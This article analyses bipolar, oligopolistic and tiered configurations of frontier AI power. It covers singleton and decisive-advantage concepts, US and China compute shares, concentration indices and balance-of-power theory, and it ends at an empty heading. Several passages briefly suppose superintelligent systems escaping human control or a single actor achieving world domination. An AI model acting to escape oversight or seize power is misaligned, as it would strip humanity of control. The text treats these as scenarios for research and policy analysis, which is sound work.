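# Bipolar and oligopolistic configurations of advanced AI power

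## What lies between one dominant AI actor and many equals

The configuration of AI power is how many actors are at the frontier of artificial intelligence (the most capable systems at a given time) and how far behind everyone else is. It can range from a single actor controlling advanced AI to many actors of about equal strength sharing it. Bipolar and oligopolistic configurations fall between these extremes, such as when two states are well ahead of the rest, or when a handful of companies can each build frontier systems, often with many others using older models. Research on these configurations draws on international relations, where scholars have debated since the 1960s whether the world is more peaceful with two great powers or several, and on a newer literature about what happens to political power if machines outperform people at most kinds of work.

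Some of that newer literature distinguishes only two outcomes. *The polarity problem*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "unipolar" for a future shaped by one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than existing human actors) and "multipolar" for one shaped by several. This puts two rivals in the same category as two hundred, although they are unlikely to behave the same way. Two governments can negotiate directly, and each can use its intelligence service to monitor the other, but either may also panic at a gap between them that two hundred competitors would barely notice.

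### Poles, singletons and decisive leads

A pole is an actor, usually a state or a bloc of states, that no other single actor can coerce or disregard. The term comes from international relations, where *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* finds hardly any consensus on what polarity means or how to measure it, beyond the premise that it counts the great powers. Under one common approach, based on capabilities, a system is bipolar when two states are substantially more powerful than all others. Coercion and disregard are harder to measure than warheads or data centres, but they separate importance from power. A small state whose factories make a part that every AI chip needs is impossible to disregard, but if a large neighbour can coerce it, it is not a pole.

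In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A dominant state can be too strong for anyone to balance against and still fall far short of this, so a world with one pole is not necessarily a singleton. The concept is also wider than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that keeps out of sight, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Two superpowers that governed AI jointly (a condominium) would also form a singleton if they decided as one on everything important and could stop any third party from challenging them, because a world is bipolar only while its two powers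 can disagree and act on their disagreement.

Bostrom gave reasons for and against a singleton, and both are relevant to intermediate configurations. A singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, especially arms races. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too. In a divided world, a stagnant or cruel state may lose ground to its competitors, its people may leave, and more successful neighbours offer a model for reform. Perhaps a world with a few poles could keep some of both benefits, with few enough parties to reach agreements and more than one society to learn from or flee to. It could just as well combine the drawbacks, with enough rivals for a race and too few for anyone to restrain them. The main question about intermediate configurations is which of these outcomes is more likely.

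Bostrom's second term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. It is a capability, so an actor might have it and decline to use it, never creating the political order that Bostrom calls a singleton. States might also form a singleton by treaty without any of them having had the advantage. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. An actor might be able to wreck the world but not rule it, which is roughly the position the large nuclear powers are already in towards one another.

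How long an intermediate configuration can last depends heavily on whether one actor can gain overwhelming power over all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by this and related questions. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain such power, which would make every duopoly or club temporary. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent systems, whoever builds them. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work without enabling one actor to prevail militarily over the rest. On that view, a world of several powers could last a long time.

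The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts the dominance view. He argues that Chinese developers trail American ones, but not by years, so unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States might be no more able to keep a monopoly on superintelligence than it was on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, the article's author, points out that the history of the bomb supports both sides. Getting it first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War.

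### Two variables and four imagined worlds

Three structures lie between one dominant AI actor and many equals. In a duopoly, or bipolar configuration, two actors are well ahead of all others. Today the two are usually taken to be the United States and China. In a club, or oligopoly, a handful of actors, usually companies, can each build frontier systems. In a tiered world, a few actors hold the frontier, older capability is widely available, and an actor's rank determines how new a model it may use. A tiered world therefore has a duopoly or a club at the top, but the term also describes the access that everyone else has.

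Two variables are enough to tell these structures apart: the number of actors at the frontier and the lag, which is the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader already has. Four hypothetical worlds show how they combine.

| Imagined world | Actors at the frontier | Lag of the rest | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state automates AI research and keeps the results secret | 1 | 3 years and growing | One dominant actor, and a singleton if it can stop all challengers |
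| Two states each run a large programme and hold nearly all the advanced chips | 2 | 3 years | Duopoly |
| Five companies rent out models that nobody else can download or copy | 5 | 3 years | Club |
| The same five companies lead, but free models follow close behind | 5 | 8 months | Tiered world |

A world of many equals emerges if the number of actors at the frontier rises into the dozens, or if the lag of the rest shrinks to almost nothing. Renting a model does not shorten the lag. In the third world, a hospital or a foreign ministry may use the newest model on the day of its release and still be three years from building one, so it depends on its supplier's goodwill. The number of actors at the frontier is also less exact than it looks in the table, because it depends on the cut-off. Three companies might be within three months of the leader, and five within six months.

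*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, uses a similar pair of axes, the concentration of AI development and the speed of AI progress. Its scenario "Big AI" resembles the club in the table. Training costs run into billions, American firms have preferential access to the strongest computing clusters, developers keep their best models closed for fear of liability, and a small oligopoly sets terms for the global AI economy. One ending of another scenario, "Decentralised Mayhem", is closer to the tiered world. A second company matches the leader's breakthrough after four months and publishes the model's parameters with safeguards attached. A research collective breaks the safeguards before the end of the year, and criminals use the uncensored versions for automated hacking. These stories are not forecasts, but they differ largely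 because of the lag.

The same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in capability, depending on the speed of progress. Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every *d* months. A follower who is *L* months behind then trails by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). An eight-month lag is a factor of about 1.6 if the doubling time is twelve months, and a factor of 4 if it is four months. A tiered world could therefore become a club or a duopoly because progress at the top sped up, even if no follower slowed down. How a factor of 4 on a test translates into power over others is far less certain.

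### States and companies

The number of actors can depend on whether one counts states or companies. The United States is a single pole when seen from Beijing, but it contains several rival developers. *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. China also has rival developers, whose interests do not always match the state's, but Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command.

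Merging AI projects could change how states behave even if the number of states at the frontier stays the same. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would follow if the West combined all its work on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people do, into one project. Pooling Western computing capacity could lengthen the American lead and ease the pressure to hurry. It could also prompt China to merge its own developers or try harder to steal the finished models. Forethought finds the net effect on the US–China race unclear. The effect on the rest of the world is easier to predict. Access to AI there would probably be worse, because a single project would lack the strong incentive that competing firms have to sell good products to many people at low prices. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that such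 a merger would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

It is harder to say whether a company can be a pole, because its government may be able to suspend its sales. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control order of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two of the company's models, and to comply it had to disable both for every customer. Anthropic is difficult to disregard. Segal notes that the US military was using its Claude model to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. But the US government can coerce it, so Anthropic does not meet the definition of a pole when states are counted. It can meet the definition when only companies are counted, since no rival developer could have issued that order. A developer can therefore be a pole in the company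 layer while its government is the pole in the state layer.

For a customer abroad, the two layers are hard to separate. In *Anthropic wyłącza swoje najlepsze modele AI po wydaniu zakazu przez rząd USA*, the Polish business site Forsal.pl described the suppliers as an oligopoly of American firms that depends on arbitrary decisions by the US administration. Washington can halt a developer's sales in an afternoon, but it could not replace the developer as easily. As Segal observes, the knowledge of how to build the models, and of where they are weak, resides mainly in the companies. Companies could even come to outrank governments. In "Silicon Blackmail", one ending of the "Big AI" scenario, Özcan and colleagues imagine a few firms that control AI so completely that governments can no longer challenge them, which would make those firms poles without qualification.

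### Three meanings of "stable"

Someone who calls a duopoly stable may mean that it will not lead to war, that none of its members will be eliminated, or that the number of poles will stay the same. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, the political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964) combined these meanings, defining a stable system as one that keeps its essential characteristics and in which no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive and large-scale war does not occur. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose use a narrower definition in their theory of the balance of power, where a system is stable when no state could lose its sovereignty. They use "resource stability" for a condition in which the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies are more vigorous than others.

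Peace among great powers, the survival of states and a constant number of great powers do not always occur together. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795 without fighting one another over it, so a state vanished while the number of great powers stayed the same. In the Crimean War several great powers fought, and all of them survived as great powers. The Cold War ended without a direct war between the superpowers, but the collapse of the Soviet Union left only one of them.

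A prediction of peace between two AI powers does not imply that both will remain poles. One could pull ahead through faster research and growth until the other had to accept its terms, without any attack or broken treaty. Resource stability, as Ordeshook, Niou and Rose use the term, does not rule out this kind of change.

### Four tests

Configurations can be compared by how they handle racing, arms control, misuse and lock-in. Racing means giving up safety or caution for speed because a rival may develop more advanced AI first. It requires at least two closely matched actors, so duopolies and clubs are much more exposed to it than a lone leader with a long lead. Arms control depends on whether the actors at the frontier can agree to limits and check that the others observe them. This should be easier with fewer parties, provided they trust the checks.

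Misuse is the risk that someone other than the leading AI powers causes harm, such as a criminal group that obtains a model able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The least careful developer may set the level of safety for everyone, because one careless release can undo the caution of four competitors. Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance might be perpetually stable, and Forethought worries that concentrated power could let a small group seize permanent control. Having several poles seems to guard against lock-in, unless they collude against everyone else.

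No combination of lag and number of frontier actors does well on all four criteria. A long lag keeps dangerous models away from criminals but leaves most of the world at the mercy of a few actors. A short lag spreads power more widely, which also gives more people the means to do harm. Adding actors at the frontier makes it harder for one of them to impose its values, but it also means more rivals who might race and more parties needed for an agreement.

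### The position today

Segal describes the AI world as "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant, and in the same essay calls the frontier developers powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. These descriptions are compatible because the first concerns states and the second concerns companies. The duopoly is lopsided, with about 75 percent of global AI computing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025, but China is still a pole if Washington can neither coerce nor ignore it. Below these two, middle powers such as the European Union, India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to gain an edge in chips, energy or talent, though Segal thinks they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Chinese developers also publish models that anyone can download, and Wang reports that users abroad, including some American technology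 companies, have adopted them. The present world therefore combines a duopoly of states with a club of companies, and has some features of a tiered world below them.

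## How concentrated frontier AI is, and how that is forecast

The number of AI powers depends on the measure used. Researchers mostly measure chips owned, chips used, the computation spent on training models, the capability of those models, or revenue. Cloud companies, including some that build no leading model, own the most chips, while developers who rent from them rank higher by chips used than by chips owned. Ranking by capability can place a small laboratory with an excellent model alongside a much larger company. Revenue depends partly on whether developers charge for their models or give them away.

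### Turning shares into a number of actors

Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of everyone in it:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares more weight. H equals 1 if one actor has everything and 1/n if n actors have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/H, is therefore the effective number of actors, meaning the number of equal actors that would produce the same index. Competition authorities usually write the shares as percentages, which puts the maximum at 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines set the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market at 1,800, equivalent to about 5.6 equal firms.

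Segal cites shares of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, which match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If the remaining 10 percent belonged to a single actor, H would be 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595, or about 1.7 effective actors. Splitting that 10 percent among ten countries would barely change H, because the squares of small shares are tiny.

An effective number of 1.7 does not mean that there are 1.7 poles, because markets with different structures can have the same effective number. It is 4 when four companies each have a quarter of the market, but also when one company has half and thousands of small ones share the rest. The first market would be an oligopoly, while the second might have one dominant actor. The index also does not show whether the holder of 15 percent is strong enough to resist coercion.

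### Chips owned and chips used

The most detailed public figures on chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI divides chip makers' sales among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, then converts the chips into H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American owners.

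These ownership figures are a poor guide to who can build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they barely appear in a ranking of owners. Oracle ranks near the top, but it mainly rents out its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their products.

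| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The squared shares add up to about 0.22, so the five developers count as 4.5 effective actors, close to the maximum of 5. The order at the top is uncertain because Epoch AI has to estimate how much of their parent companies' computing fleets Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory get. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

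The result also depends on who is counted. The table omits Chinese developers and everyone who uses AI chips for other purposes, such as recommending videos or running freely available models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably account for less than half of the world total, with OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20 percent. The five had about 38 percent of the world total if 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, which is Epoch AI's reference figure. If thousands of small users shared the other 62 percent, the effective number would be about 31. The figure of 4.5 is more useful for judging how evenly matched the leading developers are, and the 38 percent for judging how much of the world's AI computing they could direct if they acted together.

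Companies' shares of the computing power in use can change much faster than their shares of ownership. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. That capacity is roughly a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

### The American and Chinese shares

Concentration is much greater when measured by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch last updated the database on 12 November 2026. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, reports that the American share of new compute rose from 60–63 percent in each year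 from 2022 to 2024 to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips, but they were weaker and provided less than 10 percent of the computing power.

With shares of 72, 10 and 18 percent, the effective number is 1.8, compared with 1.7 in the earlier example. The two datasets cover different things, so the difference is not evidence of a trend, but it does show a weakness of the index. The American lead over China is about seven to one in the newer figures and five to one in the older ones, yet the effective number is higher because the rest of the world has a larger share. The effective number of actors could therefore rise even as a duopoly gave way to one dominant state.

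China's total compute is uncertain. The ownership figure of just over 5 percent excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all Chinese compute and would raise China's share of the world total to roughly 8 percent. Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to estimate the flow in two ways, from chips diverted out of legitimate supply chains and from chips sold in China. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected.

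Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes this remote access in a supply-side count and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague working separately at ChinaTalk reached the same figure by estimating how much compute Chinese AI services need. That second estimate relies on a guess that only a fifth of China's installed chips are working at any one time, so the match is weaker support than it first appears. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports the institute's estimate that nearly a quarter of the supply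 comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggling. If so, a count of legally acquired chips inside China misses over two-fifths of what its developers can use.

Individual data centres are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

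Frontier AI is most clearly bipolar when measured by training compute. Poleg points out in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. But developers of closed models seldom disclose how much compute they used, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its data on these models has been limited since early 2025.

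### How far apart the models are

The two countries look much closer in what their models can do. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. That percentage comes from Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. A percentage difference between these scores means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. This is a small advantage, but many of the questions people ask may be too easy to show which model is better at difficult work.

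The gap between American and Chinese models is clearer on harder tests. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The leading public American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47. The index's makers had recently changed its method, so part of the apparent widening of the gap may come from the choice of tests.

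The time by which Chinese models trail American ones has been fairly steady. Hindustan Times puts it at around six months "for some time", and the Institute for Progress estimates 6.5 months, despite an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute. According to Heffernan, the institute calculates that this advantage alone would produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover roughly half of it through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Shares of compute are therefore a poor substitute for measured capability, though they may still be a good guide to how many copies of a model a country can run.

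Open-weight models trail the frontier by a similar margin. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were four months behind in general capability. Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months in September, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the national lag and the open-weight lag partly measure the same thing.

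The lead changes hands more often than these lags suggest. By one count, it changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. The industry can still be very concentrated if the same few developers keep replacing one another. The lead could change several times without a newcomer six months behind getting any closer to it.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If the leading developer keeps its best system for internal use, its true lead is longer than the published one, but the lead could be shorter if a rival also has an unreleased system. A six-month gap between releases could therefore correspond to a true gap of three months or twelve.

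China hardly looks like a second pole when measured by revenue. Its six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Free models and low prices presumably account for some of this difference, but it still matters because revenue helps pay for the next generation of chips.

### How to forecast a share

The simplest forecast of concentration needs a starting share and two growth rates. Suppose a group of developers has a share s₀ of the world's compute, its compute grows by a factor g each year, and the world total grows by a factor G. After t years its share is:

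s(t) = s₀ × (g/G)ᵗ

If two developers together hold 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, their combined share after three years is 0.20 × (4/3)³, or 47 percent. If the two were equal in size, each would then hold less than a quarter of the world's compute. Epoch AI uses the same growth rates to illustrate what might happen to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would together hold around 80 percent within five years.

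Small changes in the assumed growth rates greatly change the projected share. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate and the two developers still quadrupled their compute each year, their share would reach 82 percent in three years instead of 47 percent. If their compute grew only as fast as the world total, their share would stay at 20 percent.

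The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. At the original growth rates, the formula gives a share of more than 100 percent after about five and a half years. Well before then, the developers would have to take chips from other users or pay for much faster production. Spending on AI data centres and chips is already close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that for the leading developers to keep quadrupling their compute after absorbing most of the supply, that spending would have to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

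In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their compute grew at those rates from its estimated levels at the end of 2025, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI as the leader after about 16 months, but the effective number of developers would stay almost the same. Spending is only a rough proxy for compute because chips get cheaper for the same performance.

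Even a correct forecast of H100-equivalents could mislead about what the chips can do. The unit measures peak speed and ignores memory and the connections between chips, which both matter when AI agents work through long tasks. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for such work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times. Developers with the newest chips may therefore have gained more than their share of H100-equivalents implies.

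### Published forecasts

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that the world's AI compute will grow by 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. It also forecasts that compute use will concentrate in the leading companies, with the largest two or three each at 15–20 percent. OpenAI had 10–15 percent of operational compute at the end of 2025.

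China could remain a pole but have fewer developers at or near the frontier after a shakeout among its smaller ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and are thought to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, whereas DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need a stream of new models to attract funding. An analyst quoted by Hindustan Times calls stalling "an existential risk" for such firms.

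In most forecasts, China falls further behind the United States in AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent as much in 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. Imports could quickly narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in a single year would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

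The Institute for Progress expects the compute available to China to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 figure, ServerNews reports. If the world total grew 2.5-fold over the same period, China's share would fall by about a quarter. Much of the increase in China's compute would come from foreign clouds, where its access would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. New American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies put that part of the forecast in doubt.

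Predictions about capability disagree more. The new restrictions and developers' stronger defences against distillation could widen the Chinese lag to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware. In June 2026, before these restrictions, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027. Hindustan Times reports that Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". Matching Fable would be compatible with a longer lag, since a Chinese model could equal the Fable of June 2026 and still be nine months behind the newest American models.

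## When a system of a few powers is stable

Two papers from 1964 reached opposite conclusions about how many great powers make the world safest. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, favoured two, while Deutsch and Singer favoured more because they expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved away from bipolarity. In the 1980s game theorists modelled the problem as a few states of known strength that can attack one another, form alliances or buy off an attacker. Nearly all of this work concerns states with armies and territory, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly.

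### Two poles or several

Waltz begins his case with the claim that great powers of similar strength need their allies too much to restrain them. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, his 1988 restatement, compares two crises. When Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914, Germany had to follow, because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could oppose both and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, because it did not depend on either for its security. A superpower can set its policy with its main rival in mind, but the most reckless member of an alliance of equals can pull the others into a war.

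His next premise is that two powers always know where the danger lies. With five, it is unclear who will stand up to an aggressor. German leaders before both world wars hoped that their opponents would fail to unite, and Neville Chamberlain could treat the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938 as a quarrel among distant strangers. Once there were only two powers, any Soviet gain looked like an American loss, so Harry Truman could not dismiss the invasion of Korea in the same way. Waltz (2000) later added that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies with the number of powers, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate.

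Waltz accepted that this vigilance leads to overreaction. Two powers that treat every event as a contest will buy too many weapons and may fight limited wars. He thought overreaction was a lesser evil than miscalculation, which can end in war between the great powers. People in Korea and Vietnam have reason to rank the two differently, because wars that were limited for the superpowers killed millions there.

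Waltz also expected two very large powers to trade little with each other and therefore to have less to quarrel about. This was true of the United States and the Soviet Union, but it fits the United States and China poorly, because Chinese developers still want American-designed chips. Analysts also disagree about whether the present world is bipolar. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, but the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, which takes account of the economic rise of middle powers, describes the overall distribution of power as "unbalanced multipolarity".

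Deutsch and Singer gave two reasons to expect less conflict among several powers than between two. First, with only two camps, every dispute sets the same opponents against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With several powers, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next, so lasting hostility is less likely. Second, adding powers leaves each government with less attention for any one rival. In a system of n powers, a government that divides its attention evenly gives each rival a share of 1/(n − 1), which is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. If an arms race needs some minimum of mutual attention, adding powers should make arms races less likely.

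Waltz and his opponents agreed that governments pay less attention to each rival as the number of powers grows. Waltz expected this to make governments miss dangers, while his opponents expected it to make them provoke each other less. But governments don't have to divide their attention evenly, which weakens the opponents' view. Britain and Germany each had several rivals before 1914, yet they raced to build battleships against each other.

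In Deutsch and Singer's model, even systems of several powers destroy themselves in the long run, though more slowly than tight bipolar ones. As an example, they cited the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They hoped that having more powers would allow time to find a better basis for world order.

### What the wars of 1815 to 1965 suggest

Part of the dispute arises because the two sides used "bipolarity" in different senses, which Wayman separated in *Bipolarity and War* (1984). A system is power bipolar when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without help. It is cluster bipolar when nearly all states belong to one of two hostile camps. Waltz's argument about allies requires power bipolarity, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about cross-cutting ties requires that the system not be cluster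 bipolar. Both arguments can hold in a world with two dominant powers and many states on good terms with each, which is roughly how Wayman classified Europe in the early 1970s.

He tested the idea on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, measuring their capabilities and alliances about every five years. The two kinds of bipolarity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. When the two strongest states held less than half of all great-power capabilities, three-quarters of the wars were large, including both world wars. When they held more than half, three-quarters were small. Looser alliance blocs were followed by less war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but by more war in the nineteenth.

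Wayman called his analysis preliminary, and his threshold of one half is generous. Under it, the system counts as power bipolar for about two-thirds of the period, which must include decades that Waltz would have called multipolar. The results for alliances also depend on which blocs one counts. Bueno de Mesquita, another political scientist, found more war in the twentieth century when there were more blocs, but he included blocs of small states. Wayman objected that this gave a cluster of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO.

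The best evidence for Waltz's view is the Cold War, which is a single case. Both superpowers also had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, so it is impossible to tell from history how much of the peace came from there being only two of them.

### Who survives among two, three or four

Wagner (1986) formalized the argument in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*. In the model, states hold shares of a fixed stock of resources, and a state or coalition with more than half can overpower the rest and take their resources. A system is stable if no state disappears, even if some of them fight.

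If two states split 100 units of resources 60 to 40, the stronger attacks and wins. The weaker has no one to ally with, and handing over resources would only widen the gap. If they split the resources evenly, neither can win, but a shift of one unit is enough for one to defeat the other.

Suppose three states divide the 100 units, with 40 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C, and A and B attack C. Once A has taken 11 units from C, it holds 51 and can turn on B. B would need to take 16 to turn on A. Each attacker therefore has to stop the other from taking too much, which gives it a reason to rescue C. Wagner saw attackers' inability to control their allies as an important protection for potential victims.

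C can also save itself by giving A 10 units, which changes the distribution to 50, 35 and 15. A now has exactly half and cannot defeat B and C together, but any further gain would give it a majority, so B has to help defend C. B cannot safely attack C either, because A might seize a piece of C during the fighting. C loses 10 units instead of all 25. It would have had to give B 15 units to bring B up to 50.

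*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) developed this idea. Leaders in the theory want more resources but put their country's survival first. The division into 40, 35 and 25 protects every state's existence but not its resources, since C survives but may have to give some of its resources up. At 50, 35 and 15, no state can profitably threaten another, so every state's existence and resources are safe.

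Whether C transfers resources or finds an ally depends on timing. Wagner pointed out that the transfer works only if B cannot respond before it is complete. If B can make a counter-offer, B and C do better by joining forces, with 60 units against 40.

Having more than two states does not protect all of them. If four states hold 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent of total resources, any two of the large ones have a majority without the smallest. The three large states can divide the smallest among themselves, much as Poland's neighbours did, and none would gain a majority, since even one that took all of it would hold only 40 percent.

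Wagner showed that systems of two to five states can be stable when total resources are fixed, and that in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. He also found that the more durable peaceful distributions are unequal. Perhaps most surprisingly, he found that a greater ability to make binding agreements can reduce stability. In the three-state example, an enforceable treaty could give A 10 of C's units and B the other 15. A and B would then have 50 each and no need to fear each other, but C would be eliminated. An agreement that two AI powers can verify may likewise make them safer while endangering a third. In their later paper *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook assumed that agreements could not be enforced and asked when self-interest alone would protect every state.

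In the model, two states are safe only at exact parity, because even a small advantage guarantees victory. This seems to contradict Waltz, but nuclear weapons can make an attack ruinous even for a much stronger state. If an attacker needed three times the defender's resources, a split of 70 to 30 would be stable. The American share of AI compute is about seven times China's, a gap too large to be stable even then if compute alone decided wars, but other factors also matter, including China's nuclear arsenal and industry.

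### The advantage of looking harmless

A puzzle about a three-person duel shows how weakness can help. One duellist never misses, the second hits 80 percent of the time and the third hits 50 percent. They draw lots for the order and take turns firing until only one is alive. The two better shots aim at each other, because each is the other's greatest danger. The worst shot does best to miss on purpose until one of the other two is dead, and then takes the first shot at the survivor.

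The perfect shot survives the opening exchange 60 percent of the time. Half the time he fires before the second-best shot and kills him, and when he fires second, there is still a 20 percent chance that the second-best shot missed. The worst shot then has a 50 percent chance of beating the perfect shot, or about a 56 percent chance of beating the second-best. Overall, the worst shot survives 52 percent of the time, the perfect shot 30 percent and the second-best 18 percent.

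A third AI power might similarly gain by staying out of a struggle between two leaders. But if the two better shots in the three-way duel agreed to shoot the worst one first, he would fire at most once before he died. The duel's rules also guarantee that someone dies, whereas real powers can all choose not to attack. There is little historical evidence to draw on. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on systems with three great powers, attributes the lack of research on them to the absence of a modern example.

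### Why a declining power may attack

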